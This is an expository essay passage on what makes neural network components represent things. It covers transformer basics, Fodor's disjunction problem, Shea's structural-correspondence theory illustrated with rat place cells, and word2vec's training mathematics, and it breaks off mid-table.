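# How Structure and Task Fix What Neural Network Components Represent

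## What it means to say that part of a network represents something

An artificial neural network is a program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. People who study the insides of these networks often report that one part represents the colour red, another a city, and another the fact that a noun is plural. Mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms by which trained networks produce their outputs, rests largely on such claims, and philosophers have begun to ask what would make them true.

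Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a 2026 collection of papers on representation in brains and AI, report a "marked lack of agreement" about what "representation" means. In machine learning, it usually means any internal encoding that a model can use for some operation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think this loose sense serves engineers well enough. It causes problems when someone also says what the encoding is about. In the stricter sense that philosophers use, a representation is about something and can misrepresent it.

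### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models share a design called the transformer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates a standard test of grammar in which such a model continues the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The right continuation is "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would continue with "is".

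The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks from a fixed list. This phrase yields five. For every token on the list, the model stores an embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but lengths and angles work in it as usual. Training sets all these numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors, while a single number in a vector typically has no meaning that a person could name.

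There are two ways to measure how "nearby" two vectors are. One is the straight-line distance between their points. The other is the dot product, which you get by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results.

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ = |a| |b| cos θ

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. For a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3), the dot product is 2 + 3 = 5. The dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when the angle between them is more than 90°. A larger dot product always means a smaller distance if all vectors have the same length, but not necessarily if their lengths differ. This matters because a standard transformer constantly computes dot products but has no step that computes the distance between two tokens.

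The five embeddings now pass up through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the smallest GPT-2. Each position in the text keeps its own vector all the way up. A layer does not replace that vector. It reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result:

new vector = old vector + what attention adds + what the feed-forward step adds

Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. The attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward step works on each position alone. At the bottom of the stack, the embedding of "cabinet" is the same whether the word means a piece of furniture or a group of ministers, so researchers call it static. Higher up, the vector at that position is contextual, meaning that it depends on the surrounding words. To predict "are" at the position of "cabinet", the model needs some information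 about the plural "keys" there, and only attention can carry it to that position.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token on the list by taking the dot product of the vector at the final position and that token's output vector. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so if "are" scores two points more than "is", the model gives it about seven times the probability. This task is called next-token prediction, and the model is trained on it. A program compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next in some human text, then adjusts the model's numbers to make that token more probable in that context. The text has no labels for subjects or plurals, so if the model becomes sensitive to them, it is because they help with the prediction.

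### Vehicles and contents

Suppose a researcher claims that the vector above "cabinet" in some middle layer represents the subject as plural. The vector is a pattern of numbers inside the network, which philosophers call the vehicle. What it represents, that the subject is plural, is the content. On a paper map, the lines of ink are the vehicle and the shape of the coast is the content. A harbour in the wrong place is an error in the map's content, which is a different kind of fault from smudged ink.

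Interpretability researchers have tended to blur the distinction with the word "feature". The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote of features "connected by weights", which makes them parts of a network. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for things in a picture, such as a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions in the network's activity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers who separate the two senses can also separate research into which contents a model has learned to represent from research into which parts of the model carry them.

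The simplest candidate for the vehicle of a representation is a single neuron, whose activity is one number. Early work on image classifiers suggested that some neurons represented red or vertical edges. In larger networks, single neurons tend not to match single features so neatly, and many researchers now look instead for directions in the space of activations. The dot product of an activation vector with a vector of length one measures how far the activation points in that vector's direction. A space of 768 dimensions can contain only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore use many more directions than it has neurons, though they would interfere with one another somewhat.

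A vehicle might also be a region of activation space, so that any vector inside it counts as the same vehicle. Or it might be a relation between vectors, such as the distance and direction from "France" to "Paris".

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gave an early defence of the view that regions of activation space are the vehicles of content, meaning the things that do the representing. ("Connectionist" is the older name for neural-network research.) He wanted vehicles that would help explain how a network performs its task. Two networks trained on the same task usually end up with quite different weights and patterns of activity, so a neuron-by-neuron description of one will not apply to the other, but they can share the same clusters of activity. After training, the activation vectors in a middle layer tend to cluster, and new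 inputs often fall into the existing clusters. The network then handles them as it handled the familiar inputs in the same cluster, which is why it gets them right. For example, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk in 1987 to turn English spelling into speech sounds, and its middle layer separated vowels from consonants, although it was trained only to produce individual sounds.

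Shea's proposal describes the content to assign to a cluster but deliberately leaves open what makes the cluster have that content, as Townsend (2023) notes in a thesis on representation in neural networks. It also treats each cluster separately, so two networks can share a cluster even if nothing else in them matches. Townsend doubted that this account was complete, and trained sets of networks to classify colours by hue, saturation or lightness from the light that surfaces reflect. Networks of different design that learned the same task developed much the same arrangement of activity, and this arrangement matched independent descriptions of how the colours relate. Townsend concludes that the relations explain more about these networks than the clusters do. The experiments show that the relations are present, but it is less clear whether they explain the networks' success, since by Townsend's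 account the networks don't use some of this structure.

Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network exploits it. Transformers have an operation that compares embeddings, because attention takes dot products between vectors from different positions. Recurrent networks, an older design that compresses the text so far into one vector, have no such operation. Mallory also advises against looking for a single kind of vehicle in a transformer, because directions may carry some contents and relations between activations may carry others.

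### Labels are not enough

Some things have content only because people agree to treat them as having it, which philosophers call derived content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the examples of the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction. Thoughts seem to have underived content, since a person can think about percentages, or about stopping at a junction, without any convention that assigns the thought its meaning.

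Computers involve plenty of derived content. The words that a language model prints have their English meanings no matter what produced them. Terry Winograd wrote the meanings of "red" and "block" by hand into SHRDLU, his 1968 program for moving blocks about in a simulated world. If the vectors inside a transformer had content only in this way, they would represent whatever a researcher wrote next to them. That content could not explain the network's successes, because a label attached to a vector afterwards cannot be the reason the network chose the right verb. Interpretability researchers want contents that do explain such successes, so they need contents that the vectors have whether or not anyone interprets them.

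Looking back on their paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have internal states with content of its own without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

### Correlation is not enough either

Perhaps a state represents whatever it correlates with. Interpretability researchers find correlations with probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If a probe correctly predicts from the vector above "cabinet" whether the subject is singular or plural, even for sentences it wasn't trained on, then the vector carries that information.

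The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed in the 1980s why correlation cannot settle what a state represents. Landau and Keren give the example of a brain state that occurs whenever a dog is in view. One evening, in poor light, a horse sets it off. We would naturally say that the state represents a dog and that the person has made a mistake. But the state correlates with dogs and with horses in poor light. If correlation fixes content, then the content is "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person made no mistake. The same argument applies to any error, because whatever sets the state off becomes part of what it represents, so the state can never be wrong. This is called the disjunction problem because the unwanted content has the form "this or that". A related problem is that the state also correlates with the pattern of light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina, so correlation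 doesn't explain why it represents the dog rather than one of those.

Counting only what happens in good conditions doesn't settle what a state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if we narrow the conditions until only dogs set the state off, the state correlates just as well with "dog in good light at close range" as with "dog", so the correlation alone doesn't determine which of the two it represents.

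Language models have the same problem. Suppose a model is given the reversed phrase "The key to the cabinets" and continues with "are". If an internal state represents "plural subject", it was wrong here, but it may correlate equally well with "plural subject, or plural noun close to the verb", and on that reading it was correct. Millière and Buckner describe how a researcher could first check whether the probe reads "plural" on the failed sentence, then push the vector towards "singular", leaving everything else in it unchanged, and see whether the verb changes to "is". If it does, that state caused the wrong verb.

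Interventions like this are much better evidence than a probe alone, because they show that the model uses the information. For instance, Karim Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations made its verb agreement worse. But Millière and Buckner argue that measuring causes and effects is not enough to show that a state is *wrong*, and not just the cause of a bad output. That also requires a standard by which the state was supposed to track the subject.

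Resemblance is not enough to make one thing represent another, either. A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but it is a photograph of only one. Resemblance also runs both ways, whereas a sitter does not represent their portrait. Landau and Keren make a similar objection to the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues. In 2024, Huh's group found that as models get larger and better, even models of different kinds arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways. They proposed that the models are all converging on the structure of one reality. Landau and Keren reply that a shared arrangement does not show what either model represents. Some of the similarity may also be coincidental. Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that many of the matches vanished once they corrected for coincidences, which become more common as models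 grow.

### What could fix content

Philosophers have tried three main approaches. On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about, typically whatever reliably causes it. On structural theories, a set of states represents a set of things because relations among the states match relations among the things. On function-based, or teleosemantic, theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking or helping the system deal with, and it gets that function from a history of evolution or learning.

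Function-based theories have the most direct answer to Fodor. The horse set off a state whose function is to track dogs, so the state was in error. A drawback is that content then depends on the past. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact physical copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. On these theories, the copy would at first represent nothing because it has no history, which many people find hard to accept. Trained networks are an easier case, since training gives them a history in which some internal states survive because they help with a task.

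The approaches can also work together. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that large language models meet key conditions from all of them. Shea's later work combines structure and function. In this account, relations inside the system match relations outside it, later processing uses the match, and the match explains success at a task that the system's history shaped it to perform. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines the conditions under which a language model would represent anything on a structural account.

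This combined view can be applied to two questions about neural networks. The first is why a word's embedding has the contents it has. Its position in the space correlates with many things, including the word's usual neighbours, its grammar, its topic and perhaps the thing it names, though it is disputed whether a model that sees only text can represent things in the world. The second is why a network with different operations or training would come to represent something else. If content depends on how later processing uses a relation, and on the task this serves, then changing either one could change what the vectors represent, even if the vectors themselves look much the same.

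## How the rat's map of places gets its content

A rat that has found food in a familiar arena can return to the food from many starting points and by many routes. Many neuroscientists think the rat does this using a map in its hippocampus, a brain region that also matters for memory. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses this map as a model case for his account of content, which combines structure and function. Any content the rat's neurons have must come from what they do and how they came to do it, because nobody designed or labelled them.

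### Cells for places, and links between them

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular area. In recordings of 32 place cells from a rat in a square arena, one cell fires when the rat is in the top-right corner, another when it is halfway down the left side, and so on. The combined activity of the cells accurately shows where the rat is.

A rat could use a single place cell, for example by learning to pull a lever for food whenever the cell for the top-right location fires. That cell would have correlational content because its firing correlates with a location, the rat's behaviour depends on that correlation, and nothing compares one cell with another. So place cells alone, however precise, do not show that the rat has a map. Their arrangement in the hippocampus doesn't even match the arrangement of the places they respond to.

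Place cells are map-like because of the links between them. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, which Shea calls co-activation. The links could form by association while the rat explores, because it passes through neighbouring places one after another and the cells fire in the same order. When the rat rests or sleeps, the cells fire "offline", without input about its current position, in sequences that correspond to paths through the arena. Some sequences replay a path the rat has already taken. Others occur before it sets off and match the path it is about to take, often towards a place where it has found food before or can see food now.

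Shea supposes that the rat plans with these sequences. Several run ahead to the food, and the rat follows the one that gets there soonest. He is simplifying, since in most models activity spreads outwards from the cell for the food's location along all the links at once. This is also the least secure step in the case, because recordings show that the sequences occur, but the idea that the rat chooses a route by comparing them comes largely from models.

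### What the rat has to succeed at

A map can explain a system's success only if some outcomes count as success. Shea calls these outcomes the system's task functions, and he defines them by how reliably the system produces them and by their history.

The outcome has to be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant outside conditions. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder, for example, loses its balance, recovers, gets past the guard on the pole and still reaches the nuts. A ball that constantly shakes itself will also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this outcome isn't robust in Shea's sense because the ball doesn't respond to any input.

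The historical condition is that either someone designed the system to produce the outcome or some process has stabilized it. Shea accepts three such processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and a contribution to keeping the organism alive. His account is narrower than the definition the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973, on which a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. By Wright's definition, if a small rock in a stream stays in place because it holds up a larger rock, then holding up the larger rock is its function, which Shea's account rules out.

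Looking to the past lets an outcome explain the behaviour that leads to it. Food that the rat has not yet reached cannot cause it to run to a corner, but food it found there earlier can. Functions that depended on future benefits would also be far too numerous, because almost anything an animal does would help it in some circumstances. (Appealing to history does bring back objections such as Swampman.)

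Returning to the food easily meets both conditions. The rat can do it from different starting points and by different routes, and it learned to go there because it was rewarded for doing so. So getting to that place is one of the rat's task functions.

### A match between two relations

A structural correspondence is a way of pairing vehicles with other things so that a relation among the vehicles matches a relation among those things. Call the vehicles v₁, v₂ and so on, and let V be a relation between them. Let H be a relation between things in the world, and let f be the mapping that assigns each vehicle to one of those things. There is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

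V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Two vehicles stand in the relation V exactly when the things they map to stand in the relation H. V and H can be different kinds of relation. On a paper map both are spatial, but in the rat V is temporal and H is spatial. Shea also allows two vehicles to map to the same thing, since a brain may have more than one cell for a place.

Imagine a rat with only four place cells, which fire at four places, A, B, C and D. B is 30 cm east of A, D is another 30 cm east of B, and C is 40 cm north of B. The mapping f takes v₁ to A, v₂ to B, v₃ to C and v₄ to D. The delay between two cells is the time activity takes to spread from one to the other.

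| Cells | Delay | Places | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ and v₂ | 30 ms | A and B | 30 cm |
| v₂ and v₄ | 30 ms | B and D | 30 cm |
| v₂ and v₃ | 40 ms | B and C | 40 cm |
| v₁ and v₃ | 50 ms | A and C | 50 cm |
| v₃ and v₄ | 50 ms | C and D | 50 cm |
| v₁ and v₄ | 60 ms | A and D | 60 cm |

Let V be "less than 45 ms apart" and H be "less than 45 cm apart". V holds for only the first three of the six pairs of cells, and H holds for only the corresponding three pairs of places. This is a structural correspondence. A finer one matches each delay to a distance.

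Suppose the rat is at A and the food is at D. The sequence v₁, v₂, v₄ takes 30 + 30 = 60 ms, and the sequence v₁, v₃, v₄ takes 50 + 50 = 100 ms. If the rat follows the sequence that finishes first, it walks 60 cm instead of 100 cm. It has compared the two routes before walking either, and it picks the shorter one because the delays match the distances.

### Why correspondences are cheap

But several other correspondences also preserve the relation. V links v₂ to each of the other cells, and H links B to each of the other places, so any pairing that takes v₂ to B preserves it. Of the 24 ways to pair the four cells with the four places, six do this.

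The other 18 pairings can have a correspondence too, if we are free to choose the relation among the cells. For example, suppose we swap the first two cells, so that v₁ maps to B and v₂ to A. We can define a new relation, V*, that holds between two cells exactly when the places they now map to are less than 45 cm apart. V* holds between v₁ and each of the other cells, and it matches H by definition. Those three pairs have nothing else in common. Their delays are 30, 50 and 60 ms, and two of those delays also occur among the pairs that V* excludes.

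The relation among the things represented can be just as arbitrary. We can make the rat's hippocampus correspond to any four asteroids by pairing them with the cells in any way we like and defining a relation that holds between asteroids whenever their cells fire less than 45 ms apart.

The mathematician Max Newman made this point against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing, because any collection with enough things in it has some system of relations with any structure you name. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis, 2003) sets out the proof, which uses the same construction as V*, carrying each relation across the mapping and defining its counterpart as whatever results. Russell conceded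 in a letter to Newman. Votsis thinks he conceded too much, because we can still learn by observation which structure the world has, even if set theory guarantees that some relation with that structure exists. But this doesn't help with content, because if the mere existence of a correspondence gave a set of vehicles its content, every set of vehicles would represent everything of the right size.

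A match between two relations is easy to get only when we can choose one of them afterwards to fit the other. *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea, 2013) gives the example of a music class in which children sit in a circle, each with a parent. If one child sits directly to the left of another, the first child's parent also sits directly to the left of the second child's parent. If the adults had sat down at random, some relation among them would still match "left of" among the children, but it would probably not be "left of". A match between two relations chosen in advance is more demanding, and if it holds for a reason, people can use it, for example to find out which adult sits to the right of a given parent by looking only at the children.

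### Restrictions that remove the rivals

A theory of content therefore needs a principled way to pick out the two relations. One option would be to allow only natural relations at both ends. Shea instead restricts each end separately, according to what the system does. He calls a structural correspondence exploitable if it meets two conditions:

- Processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V.
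- H, and the things it relates, are significant to the system, given its task functions.

Sensitivity here means that a change in V causes a change later in the processing, and that this effect is the same whichever vehicles are involved. In the imaginary rat, a delay of 30 ms adds the same amount to a sequence whether it falls between v₁ and v₂ or between v₂ and v₄. This condition rules out V*, because nothing in the rat responds to those three pairs of cells in the same way. It also rules out relations based on the colour of the cell bodies or their position in the tissue.

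The condition on the world's side rules out the asteroids, because they don't affect whether the rat finds its food. Which features of the world are significant depends on the task. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that the texture of a maze's walls is usually of no use to a rat looking for food, but could become useful if the rat wanted to climb out.

Exploitable correspondences are much harder to obtain than mere correspondences. Shea observes that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the towns and mountains of India, yet the British still put enormous effort into surveying India. The survey produced a map on which a relation that people can easily see matched one that mattered to the colonial government.

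A correspondence might be exploitable without contributing to a system's success. Shea therefore finally defines an "unmediated explanatory" structural correspondence, or more simply an exploited one. It is an exploitable correspondence that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions, through an algorithm that runs on the vehicles and V. Such an explanation covers how the outcomes became stable, how the system produces them robustly, or both.

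"Unmediated" rules out correspondences that explain success only with the help of a further fact. Suppose a lamp stands at one side of the arena, so that places far apart also differ in brightness. The delays between cells would then correspond to differences in brightness as well as to distances. But differences in brightness help explain how the rat finds a short route only if we add that they vary with distance, whereas distances help explain it without that addition. Shea says that even if the match with brightness were closer, differences in brightness would still be the worse candidate for content.

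Two mappings from cells to places remain in the four-cell example: f and its mirror image, which swaps A and D. Both preserve every delay, because A and D are equally far from B and equally far from C. Correlation decides between them, because v₁ fires when the rat is at A and the rat uses that firing to tell where it is. Shea regards this kind of agreement between correlation and structure as an important reason the contents of place cells are as definite as they are.

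He gives a sufficient condition for content. If there is an exploited correspondence between the relation V on the vehicles and the relation H on things in the world, then V(vᵢ, vⱼ) represents that H holds between the things to which vᵢ and vⱼ correspond. So the 30 ms delay between v₁ and v₂ represents A and B as 30 cm apart. The condition is not necessary, because a vehicle can also get its content from correlation.

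On this account, the map can be wrong. Suppose the links through v₃ became too fast, and activity crossed each one in 20 ms. The sequence through v₃ would finish after 40 ms, and the rat would walk 100 cm when it could have walked 60 cm. Its cells would falsely represent A and C as 20 cm apart, and this error would explain the detour.

Shea accepts that the delays usually correlate with distances, but thinks that structure contributes to the map's content beyond this correlation. A fifth cell might join the network without ever having responded to a location, at 40 ms from v₁, 50 ms from v₂ and 30 ms from v₃. Only one spot in the arena, 40 cm north of A, is at the corresponding distances from A, B and C. The new cell would represent that spot because of its position among the other cells, although its firing has never correlated with anything there.

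### Near enough is good enough

No real brain would match the distances as exactly as the table does, and Shea treats the exact definition as an idealization. The rat's success has to be explained by how well the correspondence held when the rat found its food and learned from it, and a rough match can explain that. For example, if the delays were 33 and 28 ms on the route through v₂ and 46 and 52 ms on the route through v₃, the totals would be 61 and 98 ms, and the rat would still take the shorter route.

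Allowing rough matches makes some rival candidates for the content possible again. If a delay can correspond roughly to a distance, it can also correspond to slightly different distances under slightly different scales, or to vaguer relations such as "quite close". Shea proposes measuring how far each candidate was from the truth on the occasions that shaped the behaviour, and looking for the one whose accuracy fits the rat's record of success. Several candidates may fit equally well, in which case the content is indeterminate among them.

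The four-cell rat has some of this indeterminacy. If every delay were half as long, the sequences would take 30 and 50 ms, and the rat would still choose the same route. The choice depends on which sequence takes longer, so it gives no reason to prefer one scale over another. A rat that also used the delays to judge how far to run would need the scale to be right.

### A test for which correspondence a system uses

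Shea offers a rough test for identifying which exploitable correspondences a system exploits. The test is how much the system's success would change if each correspondence were more or less accurate. The one whose accuracy makes the most difference is a good candidate for fixing content.

Shea applies the test to a 2016 experiment by Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues. People learned about cartoon birds that varied in leg and neck length, and then had to morph one bird into another. Brain scans suggested that differences between patterns of neural activity matched differences between the birds on both dimensions together. If the patterns instead matched leg length more closely, that would help people do the task to some extent, but less than a closer match with legs and necks together. Overall size is a worse candidate still, because a closer match with it would hardly help and might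 even do harm. Shea is reasoning about what would happen, not reporting an intervention, so the example shows how to apply the test more than it confirms a result.

What a state represents depends on which correspondence matters most directly to the animal's success, even if another correspondence is more accurate. For example, prey animals often dart away from noises when there is no predator, so their alarm state tracks noises more accurately than it tracks predators. But the animals need to escape predators, and their success at that depends most directly on how well the alarm tracks predators.

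In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) applies a version of the test to the primary visual cortex, which looks more like a map than the hippocampus does. Neighboring cells there respond to neighboring points in the visual field. One hypothesis is that this arrangement saves energy, because these cells need strong connections to each other and shorter connections use less energy. If that is the only reason for the arrangement, you could move some of the cells without changing what they respond to or connect to, and the animal would see as well as before. So the distances between the cells would match distances in the visual field without representing them.

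### Monkeys, bees, eyes and a car

The definitions are easier to judge against cases where a correspondence is present but it's doubtful that anything uses it.

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can put the calls in that order and get a structural correspondence with height. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds without comparing it with the other two, and nothing in its behaviour depends on the order we gave them. So the order doesn't represent anything, though each call has correlational content.

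The honeybee's dance is a harder case. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of the dance to the vertical gives the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. If the dance turns by 10 degrees, so does the direction. This order is a real feature of the dances, and it has advantages. If no bee had ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, the first such dance would still have a definite meaning, and a bee that misread an angle slightly would still fly in roughly the right direction.

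Even so, Shea denies that relations between dances represent relations between directions. A follower takes in one dance and flies off without comparing it with another, so the first condition on an exploitable correspondence fails. He calls the dances an organized system of signs, which is useful because separate signs on separate occasions follow one rule. A structural representation, by contrast, has several parts that the system uses together on a single occasion. A bee that watched two dances and flew to the nearer patch of nectar would come much closer to having a structural representation.

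A system can even compare two vehicles without having a structural representation. When your eyes converge on an object, the angle between their lines of sight is larger the closer the object is. Suppose one signal in the brain represents the direction of the left eye, another represents the direction of the right eye, and the brain uses the difference between the signals to guide your hand. This difference is a relation between vehicles, but it has correlational content. It represents how far away the object is, which is not a relation between the two eye directions that the signals represent.

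The philosopher Robert Cummins imagined a car that gets through a winding track with no sensors. A card with a slot in it moves through the car as the wheels turn, and a pin in the slot steers the car. Where the slot bends to the right, the car turns right. If the slot has the correct shape and the car starts in the correct place, it reaches the end without hitting the walls.

Shea adds details that make finishing the track a task function. Someone designed the car to finish the track, and it can do so from various starting points because a mechanism first sets the pin to the matching point on the card. After that, the car's only information about its position is how far its wheels have rolled. As they roll, the car moves the card by a corresponding amount, which brings the pin to the part of the slot for the next stretch of track. This works only because distances along the card correspond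 to distances along the track, so the car exploits that correspondence.

Now suppose the car could detect its location at every moment and set the pin accordingly. The card and its slot could stay the same, and the car would make the same turns, but each pin position would just be a cue for a certain turn. The distances between positions would no longer help explain how the car finishes, so they would no longer represent distances on the track. Changing how the car uses the card would be enough to change what the card represents.

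### The relation has to exist before we ask what uses it

If use matters so much, perhaps it could also create the relation. The psychologist Randy Gallistel allowed something like this in *The Organization of Learning* (1990), a book that partly inspired Shea's account. Gallistel held that a brain process represents an aspect of the environment when there is a "functioning isomorphism" between them, which means that the animal solves problems about that aspect by operating on the brain process. He distinguished direct isomorphisms, such as one spatial layout mirroring another, from indirect ones. Written numerals, for example, have no physical order that matches the order of the weights they stand for, and are ordered only under a code for interpreting them. Gallistel thought indirect isomorphisms could be enough for content.

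Shea thinks this is too permissive. A system might work like a look-up table, with a separate entry for each symbol and the response it should produce, and never relate one symbol to another. But we can always call two symbols "similar" if they produce similar responses, and this relation among the symbols will match some relation among the situations they are for. Artiga describes a light-sensitive cell in these terms. A list of the cell's firing rates, with the light level and effect that go with each, would explain everything the cell does for the animal. You could reassign the firing rates, and the animal would do just as well as long as each rate still went with one light level and had the right effect.

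Shea requires V to be a relation that exists independently of how later processing responds to the vehicles. If similar responses were enough to relate two vehicles, every look-up table would contain a map, and Newman's problem would return. The delay between two place cells meets this requirement because it exists whether or not the rat uses it to choose a route. Use determines which of the many such relations matter. If processing in the hippocampus stopped being sensitive to the delays, the delays would remain, but the correspondence would no longer be exploitable.

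A relation can be independent of the processing that uses it without existing before that processing. Before children learn to count, "three" and "four" are just two sounds. After they have memorized the sequence, each number word tends to bring the next one to mind, and their later reasoning can use this new link. In a system that learns, a relation and the processing that depends on it may also develop together. Shea mentions that this can happen when a neural network's activation space takes shape during training.

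### Two questions about exploitation

Williams divides exploitation into two questions, which makes the idea easier to apply to an artificial network. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether a relation between vehicles affects later processing. The second, success relevance, is whether the system does better at its tasks the more closely that relation matches something outside the system.

To illustrate a failure on the first question, he borrows an example from Shea's earlier paper *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match some relation among things around you, but no process in the brain takes those differences as input, so the colours represent nothing. For the second question, Williams imagines a frog whose brain is sensitive to distances between patterns of neural activity. By chance, these distances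 match those between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog passes on causal sensitivity but fails the second question, because the asteroids have nothing to do with how well it catches flies.

Success can also depend on a match when nothing is sensitive to the relation itself. In a dispute over whether structural representations differ from simple detectors, Artiga gives the example of a bee that learns to associate a colour with nectar. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees nearby learn to link pink with nectar, while bees by a field of sunflowers learn to link yellow with nectar. When the paint disappears, the first group does worse, because its learned link does not match a lasting connection in the world. But these bees probably have no further mechanism that responds to the strength of the link. Shea's rat does have something like this, since its choice of route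 depends on how long activity takes to cross the links.

The two questions call for different experiments. To test causal sensitivity, a researcher could change the relation between two vehicles and see whether later processing changes. To find out which of several outside structures the relation represents, Williams suggests making it match one structure more closely, then the other, and comparing how much each change improves performance. The researcher has to measure performance on the system's actual task, because a change that helps with one task may not help with another. The two outside structures must also differ somewhere. Otherwise, any change that brings the internal relation closer to one brings it equally close to the other.

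## What a word2vec embedding represents

Word2vec is a program that reads a large amount of text and produces a static embedding, a single vector, for each word in its vocabulary. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released it in 2013, and it became one of the first widely used ways to make word embeddings. In a 2023 talk, Mallory began an account of content in language models with word2vec because it is simple, with no attention heads or fine-tuning.

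Word2vec is best known for arithmetic on word vectors. If you take the vector for "king", subtract the vector for "man" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is often "queen". On Shea's account, the difference between two word vectors represents a difference in meaning only if something uses that difference and the use explains success at a task. To tell whether this is the case, we need to know what the program computes.

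### Two vectors for every word

The usual version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, pairs each word in a text with the words near it, which it treats as contexts. *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) uses the example "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". If the window covers two words on each side, the contexts of "discovers" are "Australian", "scientist", "star" and "with".

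Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the word and one for when it is a context. Call them w and c. For each pair, the program takes the dot product of the word's w and the context's c, then turns it into a probability with the function

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The program uses the dot product of a word's vector and a context's vector to estimate the probability that the pair came from the text rather than from a random draw. A dot product of 0 gives a probability of one half, and larger dot products give probabilities closer to 1. For every real pair, the program keeps the word and draws *k* other contexts at random, favoring common words. Without these random pairs, the program could succeed by giving every word and every context the same long vector, since every pair would then have a probability close to 1.

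For a real context c and random contexts c₁ to cₖ, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(w · c) − log σ(−w · c₁) − … − log σ(−w · cₖ)

After each real pair, the program adds a small multiple of the context vector to the word vector. After each random pair, it subtracts one. If η is the size of the steps, the updates are

real pair: w becomes w + η (1 − σ(w · c)) c

random pair: w becomes w − η σ(w · c) c

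The context vector changes in the same way, with w and c swapped. The steps are largest when the program's estimate is furthest from the truth. Suppose the word vector for "tea" is (1, 0), the context vector for "drink" is (0, 1), and η is 0.1. Their dot product is 0, so the probability is 0.5. After one update on a real pair, the vectors are (1, 0.05) and (0.05, 1), the dot product is 0.1, and the probability is about 0.52.

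If "coffee" also occurs near "drink", its word vector moves towards the same context vector. So words with similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors, even if they never occur together.

### What the dot products settle at

Training raises a pair's dot product each time the pair occurs in the text and lowers it each time the pair is drawn at random. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg calculated where these two effects balance, assuming that the vectors have enough dimensions for each dot product to take its best value independently of the others.

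Suppose a pair occurs *n* times in the text, and would occur *m* times by chance, given how common the two words are. The program then sees it about *km* times as a random pair. Writing x for the dot product, the upward and downward pushes are equal when

n (1 − σ(x)) = k m σ(x)

Since σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) equals eˣ, this gives eˣ = n / (km), or

x = log(n / m) − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context. It is positive if they occur together more often than by chance, zero if exactly as often, and negative if less often.

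Here is a tiny text's worth of counts, with three words and three contexts.

| | drink | open | the | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 7 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| coffee | 7 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| door | 2 | 14 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

A quarter of all pairs involve "tea" and a quarter involve "drink", so by chance the two would occur together in a sixteenth of the 64 pairs, which is 4. They actually occur together 7 times. The best dot products for "tea", using natural logarithms, are:

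| Context | Observed | By chance | PMI | Best dot product if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drink | 7 | 4 | 0.56 | −1.05 |
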